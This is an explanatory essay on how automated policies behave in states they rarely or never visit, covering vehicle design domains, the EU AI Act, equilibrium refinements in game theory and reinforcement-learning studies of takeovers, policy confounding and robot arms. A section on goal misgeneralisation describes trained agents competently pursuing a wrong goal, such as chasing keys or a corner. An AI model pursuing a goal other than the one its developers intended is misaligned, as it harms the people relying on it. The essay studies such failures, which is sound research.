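Engineers of automated vehicles start by limiting the set of states. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to drive, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A change in conditions, such as fog, can put even a stationary car outside this domain. If a car leaves its domain or something fails, it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, usually a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, also requires that the system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The word "foreseeable"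 limits this duty to situations someone could have anticipated.

The EU's AI Act is much less specific. Its *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which providers may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but an accuracy figure is normally an average. The article doesn't specify which states a system must handle or what failure rate is acceptable. Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle approval law.

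The duties in Article 15 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for its changes. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the duties will now apply to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The later text at artificialintelligenceact.eu keeps the same wording on resilience, so precise tests will have to come mainly from the technical standards.

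### The price of worst-case training

Critics object that a policy trained for the worst case will be too cautious. In the flood example, suppose the car can also wait on the dry road for a reward of 0.6 per step with no risk of a flood, so that waiting forever is worth 6. If $p$ is at most 0.1, driving is worth at least 9.17, so the car drives. If the developer knows nothing about floods and allows any $p$ up to 1, driving is worth only 5.26 in the worst case, so the robust policy never moves.

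Defenders can fairly reply that this is a fault in the uncertainty set, which more data would shrink. In this example, the car waits only if the upper limit on $p$ exceeds about 0.74. But data about rare states are scarce by definition, so the uncertainty there will often stay large. Rectangularity also adds caution by allowing the worst case in every state at once. An alternative that Grand-Clément covers, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many states can depart from the expected probabilities, although such sets are generally harder to compute with.

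Robust training can also damage what a policy has learned about the actions it doesn't normally take. Some methods penalise a network if a small change to its observation changes the action with the highest estimated value. Korkmaz (2026) proves in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that in some problems a network with accurate estimates cannot avoid this penalty. For example, action A might be worth 0.005 and B 0 in one situation, while in another, one unit away, they are worth 0.8 and 1. If values change linearly in between, B overtakes A only 0.024 units from the first situation, so a policy with accurate values fails if it must tolerate changes of 0.05. It would pass if it wrongly valued A at 0.8 and B at 0.7 in the first situation.

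Korkmaz then tested agents on three Atari games by forcing them to take their second-ranked or lowest-ranked action in a varying share of states. On a scale where 0 means no loss of score and 1 means a total loss, an ordinary agent in *Bank Heist* lost 0.19 on average with its second choice and 0.40 with its last. An agent with robust training lost 0.45 with its second choice and 0.31 with its last. In all three games, the robust agents ranked these two actions in reverse order, losing more with their second choice than with their last.

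This matters if a shield vetoes the policy's first choice and falls back on its second. A shield with its own backup action, such as full braking, avoids the problem. Korkmaz's results also concern only robustness to small changes in observations, and the robust agents scored about as well as the ordinary ones when nothing interfered with them. Still, the results suggest that developers shouldn't expect such training to help in rare states generally. Agents trained this way can also fail when they take over from another agent partway through a task.

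### Nobody can list every state

The most basic objection is that a developer cannot require good behaviour in states that nobody has thought of. But a requirement can cover states without listing them. The stopping-distance formula covers infinitely many, and it works for a fallen tree or an escaped horse as well as for a parked car, provided the sensors detect an obstacle. The formula is still limited to the variables that someone included. If the designer treats $b$ as fixed, it doesn't account for ice.

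A developer can add a catch-all rule, such as slowing down whenever the car brakes less sharply than the model predicts. This rule would detect ice and other causes of weak braking that nobody had listed, but only after the car had started to brake. A vaguer rule, such as being "as resilient as possible", covers every state, but no tool can verify it. Game theorists can cover every state without describing any of them, at least in a game whose rules they have written down. They give every action a small forced probability, called a *tremble*, so that play can reach every part of the game.

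## The game-theoretic view: rational choice after every history

In the 1960s, game theorists began to require rational play after every history, because the standard definition of a solution to a game put almost no limits on what players do after an unexpected move.

### Games as trees

An *extensive-form game* is a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is an action or a chance event, and each endpoint gives every player a payoff. An *information set* groups the histories that the player to move cannot tell apart, such as poker histories that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. The same actions must be available at every history in the set, or the player could use the differences to tell the histories apart.

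A *behaviour strategy* gives probabilities for the actions at each information set, so it is a kind of policy. A robotaxi cannot tell whether a cyclist is hidden behind a lorry, so the situations with and without the cyclist are in the same information set. The strategy covers every information set, even those that the player's own earlier choices rule out.

Most of the theory assumes *perfect recall*, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. The main consequence is Kuhn's theorem, which Wolitzky (2024) gives in *Equilibrium Refinements*. It says that with perfect recall, a player who randomises at each move can achieve anything they could by choosing a complete plan at random before the game. Without perfect recall, this can fail. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice. Tossing a coin once to choose between the plans "left, left" and "right,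 right" always produces a matching pair, but tossing a coin at each move produces a mismatch half the time. A policy that sees only the latest camera image also lacks perfect recall.

### A threat that costs nothing

A newcomer is deciding whether to open a shop in a town that already has one. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2, written (0, 2). If the newcomer enters, the incumbent can accommodate, for (1, 1), or fight a price war, for (−1, −1). Farina and Sandholm use a game with these payoffs in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*.

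In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. "Enter, accommodate" and "stay out, fight" are both Nash equilibria. In the second, entering would give the newcomer −1 instead of 0, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans to do about entry. But the incumbent would not want to carry out its threat to fight if the newcomer did enter, because fighting would give it −1 and accommodating would give it 1.

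The threat is consistent with Nash equilibrium because a player's expected payoff weights each choice by the probability of reaching it, and that probability is zero off the equilibrium path. But if the incumbent would fight with probability $q$, the newcomer's expected payoff from entering is $(1-q)-q=1-2q$, so $q$ must be at least 0.5 to keep the newcomer out. Any such $q$ gives a Nash equilibrium.

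### The same threat in a learner

Now let the incumbent be a policy that learns by gradient ascent, and let $p$ be the probability of entry. The incumbent's expected payoff is

$$J=2(1-p)+p(1-2q).$$

A network usually produces a probability from an unrestricted number called a logit. With $q=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where θ is the fight logit, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=-2p\,q(1-q).$$

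The gradient is negative, so training always makes the incumbent less likely to fight, but the gradient's size is proportional to how often entry happens. For $q=0.9$, the gradient is −0.09 at $p=0.5$ and −0.00018 at $p=0.001$. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in about 14 updates at $p=0.5$ and about 6,600 at $p=0.001$.

Entry may also become rarer during training, because the newcomer is learning too. While $q$ is above 0.5, entering loses money and $p$ falls. If the newcomer's learning rate is $k$ times the incumbent's and the steps are small, the quantity

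$$\frac{1}{q(1-q)}-\frac{2}{k}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{1-p}\right]$$

stays constant. Starting from $p=0.5$ and $q=0.9$ with equal learning rates, entry falls to about 7% by the time $q$ reaches 0.5. After that, entering pays again and the players learn "enter, accommodate". If the newcomer learns ten times as fast, $p$ has to fall to about $10^{-15}$ before $q$ reaches 0.5, so in practice the incumbent never unlearns the threat.

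### Three stricter definitions

The oldest remedy is *subgame perfection*, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game. A subgame starts at a single history, contains everything that can follow, and does not split any information set. In the entry game, the incumbent's only equilibrium choice in the subgame that starts just after entry is to accommodate. Subgame perfection therefore rules out the threat, and the newcomer enters.

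Hidden information makes this requirement weak. Suppose the newcomer can open a large or a small shop, with the same payoffs as before, and the incumbent must respond without knowing the size. The incumbent's information set now contains two histories, and no subgame can start at either one because it would split the set. The only subgame is the whole game, so "stay out, fight" is subgame perfect again, even though fighting is the wrong response to either size.

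*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) defines *sequential equilibrium*, which adds beliefs. At every information set, the player assigns probabilities to the histories in it, and the rest of the player's strategy must be optimal given those beliefs. Fighting is suboptimal whatever the incumbent believes about the shop's size, so this definition rules out the threat.

Beliefs make a difference if the right response depends on the size. Suppose a price war would drive out a small shop, to the incumbent's benefit:

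| Newcomer opens | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| a large shop | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| a small shop | (1, 1) | (−2, 2) |

If the incumbent assigns probability $b$ to a small shop, the expected payoff from fighting is $2b-(1-b)$, which is at least 1 when $b$ is at least 2/3. But if the newcomer never enters, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero for $b$. Kreps and Wilson therefore require beliefs to be *consistent*, which means they must be the limit of beliefs computed by Bayes' rule from a sequence of strategies that give every action a positive probability and converge to the equilibrium.

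Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, had already put small probabilities of this kind into the game itself. In *trembling-hand perfection*, every action at every information set must have at least some small probability ε. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of these altered games as ε shrinks to zero. In the original entry game, the newcomer now enters with probability at least ε, so fighting lowers the incumbent's expected payoff and the incumbent fights with only the minimum probability ε. Entering then gives the newcomer an expected payoff of $1-2\varepsilon$, so the limit is "enter, accommodate". Selten's paper also proves that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one perfect equilibrium.

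Every equilibrium that is perfect in this sense is also sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. According to Wolitzky, perfect and sequential equilibria lead to the same outcomes for almost all payoffs. They can differ when payoffs tie, because a perfect strategy must be optimal against the small trembles themselves, not only in the limit.

These definitions assume that players find exact best responses, however small ε is. Trembles would help a learner much less than they help such players. Forcing entry in one of every 1,000 games gives the incumbent's gradient the right sign, but at $q=0.9$ the gradient is only −0.00018.

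### Wasted mistakes in zero-sum games

Threats like the incumbent's can't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's loss is the other's gain, so no action hurts both. A Nash strategy in such a game secures at least the value of the game against any opponent, though it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

*Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements* (Farina, 2021) illustrates this with the game Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a 52-card deck. Player 1 can quit, or offer Player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 1 should quit, so any guess by Player 2 is part of a Nash equilibrium. But if Player 1 makes the offer by mistake, guessing "not the ace" wins about $981 on average, while guessing "the ace" wins about $19. Both strategies guarantee Player 2 at least zero, and an algorithm that looks for any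 Nash equilibrium could return either.

Ruling out dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, would fix this example. This fix fails if Player 1 can choose to hand over the $1,000 even after a wrong guess. Player 2 might then guess "the ace", hoping that Player 1 gives the money away after that guess but not after the other.

Farina and Sandholm propose *one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium* for a machine that carries out its strategy exactly but plays against an opponent who may slip. Only the opponent trembles. If $x$ is the machine's strategy, $y$ the opponent's and $A$ the table of the machine's payoffs, the machine solves

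$$\max_{x}\;\min_{y}\;x^{\top}Ay\qquad\text{with } y_\sigma\ge\varepsilon^{|\sigma|}\text{ for every sequence }\sigma,$$

and takes the limit as ε shrinks. Here σ is a sequence of the opponent's actions, $y_\sigma$ its probability under $y$, and $|\sigma|$ its length. In Guess-the-Ace, Player 1 must make the offer with probability at least ε. "Not the ace" then earns about 981ε and "the ace" about 19ε, so the machine picks the better guess for every positive ε.

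The exponent matters because giving every sequence the same minimum probability ε, which would also make the whole tree reachable, can leave a player choosing badly after a mistake. Farina and Sandholm show this with an example in which a player who has made a bad first move can continue with an action worth up to 1 or one worth −2. To make the bad first move as rarely as possible, the player gives it just enough probability for both continuations to reach their minimum. The two continuations are then equally likely, even as ε goes to zero, so the resulting strategy takes the worse action half the time after the mistake.

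One-sided trembles are also easier to compute with, because ε changes the objective but not the set of strategies the machine can choose from. In most of the tests, the one-sided equilibrium took roughly a fifth to a quarter as long to compute as the two-sided one. The largest game was a simplified poker endgame, with 21.6 million endpoints, from the match in which the program Libratus beat top professionals. The one-sided method solved it in about 20 minutes for one player and 10 for the other, while the two-sided version failed for one of the players. Refined strategies still took 10 to 100 times as long to compute as ordinary Nash strategies.

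The refined strategies usually earned more than ordinary Nash strategies against imperfect opponents, though in Liar's Dice the ordinary ones sometimes happened to do better. The opponents were unfinished strategies from a self-play algorithm, and their mistakes may not resemble people's. There is some evidence that refinement also helps against a strong opponent. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) reports that it can more than halve exploitability when a program re-solves part of a game during play.

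Farina and Sandholm warn against using the one-sided version outside zero-sum games. If the newcomer in the entry game is a machine that never makes mistakes, entry still has probability zero, so the one-sided version does not rule out "stay out, fight".

### Which trembles?

Critics object that the answer can depend on trembles that nobody has observed. In the game with two sizes of shop, suppose the newcomer opens a large shop by mistake with probability ε and a small one with probability ε². As ε shrinks, the incumbent becomes certain that any new shop is large, and accommodates. If the probabilities are swapped, the incumbent becomes certain that any new shop is small, and fights. Both beliefs are consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense.

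Requiring a strategy to be optimal against all small trembles would avoid having to choose among them, but some games have no such strategy. Wolitzky gives an example in which Player 1 has one clearly best move and two bad ones. If Player 1 makes the best move, Player 2 does equally well with left or right. Left is the better reply to one bad move and right is the better reply to the other, so no choice by Player 2 is best against both kinds of slip.

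*Proper equilibrium*, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978, makes worse mistakes far less likely than less harmful ones. If the incumbent fights, opening a small shop gives the newcomer −2 and opening a large one gives −1. The incumbent should therefore assume that a new shop is large, and its threat to fight is no longer credible. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) that finding a proper equilibrium in an extensive-form game is in the same complexity class as finding a Nash equilibrium. But the assumption about mistakes is extreme. Wolitzky points out that people who try harder to avoid bad mistakes should make them less often, but not infinitely less often.

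Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, objects that one observed mistake does not justify assuming that every player might make every other mistake. He instead requires the opponent to take the observed action with some positive probability and otherwise play as rationally as possible. An incumbent who saw a new shop would again conclude that it was large, because that mistake would hurt the shop less.

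Other theorists try to derive the choice from general principles. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) requires, among other things, that the solution stay the same when the game becomes part of a larger one that effectively preserves the original players' strategies and payoffs. Proper equilibrium can violate requirements of this kind. In an example of Wolitzky's, adding a strategy that mixes two existing ones eliminates one of the proper equilibria, even though the player could already mix them by randomly choosing between them.

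In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) call consistency unintuitive and hard to verify, and instead use a weaker condition based on ranking histories by plausibility. In *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed that consistent beliefs may not fit any single theory of how the opponents are playing, contrary to what Kreps and Wilson had claimed.

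A developer with records of real opponents could estimate the trembles instead of assuming them. This would work for common mistakes, but the records would contain few examples of the rare ones.

### Slips and evidence

Trembles in these definitions are independent, so a player who has just made a mistake is no more likely to make another. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* accepts that this is logically consistent but questions whether it is realistic. Suppose one opponent in 1,000 always blunders and the others blunder on one move in 1,000. After a single blunder, there is about a 50% chance that the opponent is the kind who always blunders, and so about a 50% chance of a blunder on the next move. If trembles were independent, the chance of another blunder would be only 0.1%. Wolitzky describes a 1988 analysis by Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine that treats trembles this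 way, as signs of unusual preferences, and supports only a weaker refinement than sequential equilibrium.

An unexpected move may also be deliberate. *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi, 2022) analyses a game in which Ann can stay out, giving her and Bob payoffs of 2 each, or go in. If she goes in, she and Bob choose B or S at the same time. The payoffs, with Ann's first, are (3, 1) if both choose B, (1, 3) if both choose S, and (0, 0) if they differ. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, Ann stays out because both would choose S if she went in.

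If Ann goes in anyway, Bob could treat it as a slip and still expect her to choose S. But she has given up a certain 2, and she can get at most 1 from S. Going in makes sense only if she intends to choose B, so Bob should choose B too, which gives Ann 3. This reasoning is called *forward induction*. It leads to a different action from the equilibrium at the same off-path information set, although both assume the players are rational from then on.

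The incumbent's threat can become sensible for a similar reason. *Subgame Perfection*, a textbook chapter, mentions work from 1982 on an incumbent that faces one newcomer after another. Fighting the first may be worth the loss if later newcomers see this as evidence that the incumbent will fight them too.

### Testing beliefs about moves that nobody makes

It is also hard to find out whether players have the beliefs that an equilibrium assigns to them. Suppose an experimenter wants to check that Bob expects Ann to choose S if she goes in. In the equilibrium where she stays out, the experimenter never gets the chance to ask him after she has gone in. If asked beforehand, Bob gives zero probability both to Ann going in and to her going in and choosing S, so the conditional probability can't be calculated from his answers. Offering Ann a bet on Bob's choice also fails, because she knows that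 she will stay out and the bet will never be settled.

Siniscalchi's answer is *structural rationality*. A player's beliefs consist of a probability distribution $\mu(\cdot\mid I)$ over the other players' strategies for each information set $I$. A *perturbation* is a sequence of distributions $p^1,p^2,\dots$ that all give every information set of that player a positive probability, and that approach $\mu(\cdot\mid I)$ when conditioned on reaching $I$. A strategy $s$ is structurally rational if, for some perturbation,

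$$U(s,p^k)\ge U(t,p^k)\qquad\text{for every strategy } t \text{ and every } k,$$

where $U$ is the expected payoff at the start of the game. The player treats every surprise as possible, however unlikely. Unlike trembling-hand perfection, this doesn't commit the player to one theory of how surprises come about, since different perturbations may justify different strategies.

This makes it possible to test the beliefs with bets:

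1. Each player reports a complete plan for the game and chooses a bet on the other players' plans.
2. The experimenter picks one player at random and plays the game with that player, carrying out the others' reported plans.
3. That player receives one of three prizes at random: the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus for having played as reported.

The bets depend on reported plans, so the experimenter can settle them even if Ann stays out. Suppose Bob can choose a bet that pays 1 if Ann plans to go in and choose S, or one that pays 0.5 if she plans to go in at all. If he thinks the probability that she goes in is exactly zero, both bets are worth nothing to him and the experimenter learns nothing from his choice. If he thinks it is 0.001, and that she would then choose S with probability 0.9, the bets are worth 0.0009 and 0.0005, so he picks the first. This shows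 that he thinks she is at least as likely as not to choose S if she goes in. Siniscalchi proves that this works at every information set and doesn't change which strategies are structurally rational in the original game.

The proof assumes that players act on any difference in expected payoff, however small, but a real participant might well ignore an incentive as small as Bob's. It is only 0.0004, before allowing for the chance that the experimenter picks someone else or pays a different prize, and it shrinks in proportion to the probability that Ann goes in.

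## Does skill carry over to states the policy could have reached?

An experimenter can put a simulator into a state that a trained policy never visits and watch what the policy does. It is much harder to find out how a person playing a game would respond to a move that their opponent never makes. The extrapolation view predicts that competence spreads to nearby states, so a robot that can walk should also be able to carry on from the middle of another robot's stride. On the coverage view, the robot may have learned only to continue strides that it began itself.

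The evidence so far suggests that skill carries over poorly to these states once a policy's behaviour has become narrow, and fairly well if its training was varied. The cleanest experiments, from 2018 to 2023, used small networks that learned one task from scratch. Their failure rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems, though newer policies still fail in similar ways.

### One filled line in Amidar

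Amidar is a bit like Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of lines, scores the first time it covers each line segment, and has to avoid five enemies. Witty and colleagues built a copy of the game in which they could set the position of every piece. They trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action and take the highest, always from the same starting position. Then they put the trained agents into off-policy states in three ways, each time between 100 and 900 steps into a game:

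- The agent played normally and then took 10 or 20 random actions.
- The agent took over from a recorded game by one of four human players.
- The agent took over from another trained agent, such as one with a smaller network.

They also altered the board before play began. Filling in a single line segment left the agent with slightly less to do, but its reward fell to about a tenth. With segments filled in or a new starting position, agents mostly stood still, and some games ended before the agent had covered any segment. The altered boards weren't too hard in themselves, since an agent trained on boards with a few segments filled in earned 77% of the normal reward.

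Changing the board is a harsher test than a takeover, because no sequence of actions leads from the usual start to a fresh game with a line already filled in. Games lasted longer after takeovers and random actions than after board changes, and the network's value estimates were more accurate, though still always too high.

More varied training helped the most. Agents that began every training game with 50 random actions earned nearly twice as much after human starts and on all the altered boards. Training longer on the usual game made agents slightly worse in unfamiliar states. A game with no randomness and one starting position is close to the worst case for the extrapolation view, because an agent can do well by memorising a single route.

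### Taking over from a stranger

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested such takeovers systematically. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four simulated robots and four training algorithms. They ran each agent for 200 episodes, kept its best 100, and picked five states from each of those episodes. Other agents then had to continue from those states without falling over. The original agent rarely fell when it continued from the same states, so a good policy could cope with them. The researchers didn't pick states to make the new agent fall, as an opponent might.

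The table gives the percentage of falls for two of the algorithms when an agent takes over from another agent trained the same way. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from what its current policy does. SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns from stored experience and is rewarded for varied actions.

| Robot | PPO, original agent | PPO, newcomer | SAC, original agent | SAC, newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
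| Humanoid | 3.9 | 81.6 | 0.92 | 38.0 |
| Walker (two legs) | 0.0 | 70.1 | 0.78 | 26.9 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.85 | 56.5 | 0.37 | 32.6 |
| Ant (four legs) | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.63 | 2.7 |

Lan and colleagues saw that each SAC humanoid agent balanced while running by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, which differed from agent to agent. An agent taking over from another therefore had to change the robot's posture to its own without falling, which its training had hardly ever required. The Ant's good results don't show that its agents learned anything more general, because a four-legged robot rarely falls whatever its posture.

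Agents trained to withstand disturbed observations did somewhat better than ordinary PPO agents on the humanoid, falling in 63.2% of states taken from ordinary PPO agents instead of 81.6%. They did slightly worse on the two-legged walker (75.1% against 70.1%). Their training covers slightly wrong readings of familiar states, but a posture reached by another agent is a different state.

The SAC agents' value estimates partly predicted failure. When humanoids took over from other SAC agents, the average estimate was 103 in states where they went on to fall and 305 where they stayed up, compared with 590 in states from their own runs. But the estimates varied a lot within each group, and for the one-legged hopper the three averages were 337, 355 and 363, in the same order. Using the estimates to decide when to hand over control would therefore cause many false alarms and miss many falls. These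 results are consistent with the Amidar result, because an estimate can be too high everywhere and still be lowest in the worst states.

Self-Trajectory Augmentation, the training method that Lan and colleagues propose, uses this warning. It starts some training episodes from a state the agent saved earlier in training instead of from the usual start. The agent saves a state only if it earned a relatively high reward over the next 50 steps, which excludes most hopeless states. Before such an episode, the agent draws five saved states and starts from the one with the lowest estimated value, which is probably the least familiar.

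With the same amount of simulated experience, this reduced the humanoid's rate of falling after it took over from SAC agents, from 38.0% to 5.8%, without hurting its ordinary performance. Starting from a randomly chosen saved state gave 19.7%, so the choice of state mattered as well as the variety. Lan and colleagues also tried starting episodes from the states of other trained agents. The humanoid's failure rate was 13.2% with 16 such agents but 55.7% with only one, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's way of running.

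I think these results support parts of both views. The ordinary agents failed because their training had narrowed to their own way of running, as the coverage view predicts. But the improved agents never trained on states from other agents, and they still coped with about 94% of those from other SAC agents. Practicing in postures they had abandoned also helped them in postures they had never used.

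### How a habit can replace a memory

An agent can also lose a skill it had earlier in training. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrated this with a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal, then crosses the maze to two goals. It gets +1 for reaching the goal of the same colour, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. The signal appears only at the start, so the agent apparently has to remember it all the way.

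Once the agent has found the shortest routes, it always takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower one after a purple signal. Its location then indicates which goal to go to, so the network can forget the signal and still earn the same return. To test whether this happens, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO could then no longer choose the right goal, even though an agent in the original maze could have switched routes by walking.

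This is called *policy confounding*. The policy's own behavior creates a correlation, here between location and signal, and the policy then relies on it.

The formal version concerns what a network keeps from its observations. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of state $s$ that it keeps. This representation is *Markov* if $\Phi(s)$ and the action are enough to predict the reward and the next value of $\Phi$ in every state. It is *π-Markov* if they are enough in the states that policy π visits:

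$$R(s,a)=R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a),\qquad \Pr(\Phi(s')\mid s,a)=\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\Phi(s')\mid\Phi(s),a)\qquad\text{for all } s\in S^{\pi}.$$

Here $S^{\pi}$ is the set of states that π visits, $s'$ is the next state, $a$ is any action that π might take in $s$, and the superscript π marks quantities calculated from visited states only. In the maze, location and signal together are enough everywhere, but location alone is enough on the two usual routes, where the green goal always gives a reward of +1. If an experimenter put the agent at the green goal, the reward could be +1 or −1, depending on a signal that the network no longer stores.

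Suau and colleagues prove that a π-Markov representation never needs more variables than a minimal Markov one and sometimes needs fewer. A network that favours simple solutions may therefore drop a variable it will need in states the policy doesn't visit. This is another case of underdetermination, but here the agent's own behaviour removed the data that would have shown the variable was needed.

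During PPO training, the return in the icy maze first rose and then fell as the agents settled on their routes. Stopping earlier would have produced a policy that performed better on the ice, but a developer who watched only the training return would have seen nothing wrong.

DQN agents that stored 100,000 past experiences kept the skill, because the store still contained journeys from when they had wandered. With a store of only 10,000, they began to lose the skill. Taking random actions on 10% of steps prevented the loss, and replacing 20% of actions with random ones helped PPO agents. In another maze, where the agent must collect a key before going to a door at the far end of a corridor, adding random actions wasn't enough, presumably because they rarely took the agent near the door without the key.

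The problem isn't limited to memory. In a third maze, the agent could always see which row it was in, but it learned to ignore this because its usual route never entered the bottom row. It failed when a diversion forced it there. All three mazes are tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the effect is in realistic tasks, though they count the postures of Lan and colleagues' robots as an earlier example.

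### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

The humanoid that falls over has lost its skill, whereas the CoinRun agent that runs past a displaced coin still jumps over obstacles and dodges monsters on its way to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the loss of skill a failure of *capability generalisation* and the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal *goal misgeneralisation*. They argue that goal misgeneralisation could be more dangerous, since a capable agent can reach far worse states than an incompetent one.

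CoinRun agents collect some displaced coins simply because the coins are in their way, so it isn't always obvious whether an agent was seeking the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of altered levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, but the trained agent may have got more coins only because it was better at staying alive and not getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues therefore give a definition that compares two explanations of a run τ. One averages the probability of τ over agents that pursue various rewards, and the other averages it over arbitrary policies:

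$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

$R$ is a reward function, $d$ is a policy, and the two η terms are prior weights. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but its runs there are, on average, more probable under $p_{\text{agt}}$ than under $p_{\text{dev}}$. Its runs then look like those of an agent pursuing a different goal. The researchers could calculate these sums in a grid world, but the sums become impractical for larger networks and tasks.

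The wrong goal can also be an object or a colour. In one game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent kept collecting keys it could never use. In another test, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from inductive bias.

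A little variety in training can help a policy learn the right goal instead of a stand-in that usually coincides with it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agents then went for coins anywhere in the level. But agents trained in mazes with cheese near the top right corner kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear in training was quite large.

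The agent could not have reached a state with the coin in the middle of a level during training, because no action moves the coin. In policy confounding, agents create the misleading correlation themselves, as they did with location and signal in the icy maze, but here the experiment's designers created it by fixing the coin's position. The coin result is awkward for the extrapolation view in a different way from the falling humanoid, because the agents' competence did spread to the new levels, as the view predicts, and they still failed.

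### Robot arms that start in a different pose

Testing a robot arm from a new starting pose closely resembles the relay test. In the original *LIBERO-Plus* tests in 2025, new starting poses reduced the success rate of π0, an older policy in the same series as π0.7, from 94.2% to 6.6%.

Some newer policies do far better. *ΔWAM* (2026) compares several on that one-arm benchmark and on a similar two-arm benchmark. The figures are success rates in per cent.

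| Policy | One arm, usual pose | One arm, new pose | Two arms, usual pose | Two arms, new pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.0 | – | – |
| π0, repeat run | 91.3 | 40.8 | – | – |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 77.5 | 78.4 | 27.6 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 89.7 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| LingBot-VA | – | – | 92.1 | 36.2 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 44.5 | 91.2 | 53.2 |
| New policy in *ΔWAM* | 98.2 | 96.2 | 92.2 | 81.4 |

On the one-armed tasks, every policy succeeded more than 90% of the time from the usual pose, but success rates from new poses ranged from 6% to 96%. Ordinary test scores are therefore almost useless for predicting this kind of robustness. The two results for π0 also differ nearly sevenfold, so some of the variation between policies may come from how researchers set up each run. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy with 96.75% success on the standard tasks had 60.77% success from new poses without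 extra training.

The policy in *ΔWAM* learns to predict the coming video as well as the robot's actions. For each demonstrated action, a separate video model predicts what would have happened under eight slightly different actions. Training gives more weight to prediction errors wherever these predicted futures differ, so the network learns more about what its actions change and less about the background. Across all the kinds of change in the one-armed benchmark, this raised success from 79.0% to 87.8%. The predicted futures can substitute for broader coverage because they supply information about actions that nobody demonstrated. However, the policy still often failed with a new camera position, succeeding in 60.9% of one-armed trials and 19.1% of two-armed ones.

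Robot policies show a problem similar to the coin problem. *LIBERO-Plus* changed the instruction in a familiar scene from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, and made similar swaps in other scenes. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. Several policies did well with extra objects on the table but not when the target had moved. Despite their broad pretraining, they seem to have learned the target's usual position more than its identity.

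### Language models that read their own mistakes

The compounding-error bound allows for a language model that never recovers from a mistake in its own text, but we can't infer from the bound how real models behave.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later answers, using a deliberately easy task. The model has a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. They rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then checked its answer at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

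Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they also did worse when it contained errors.

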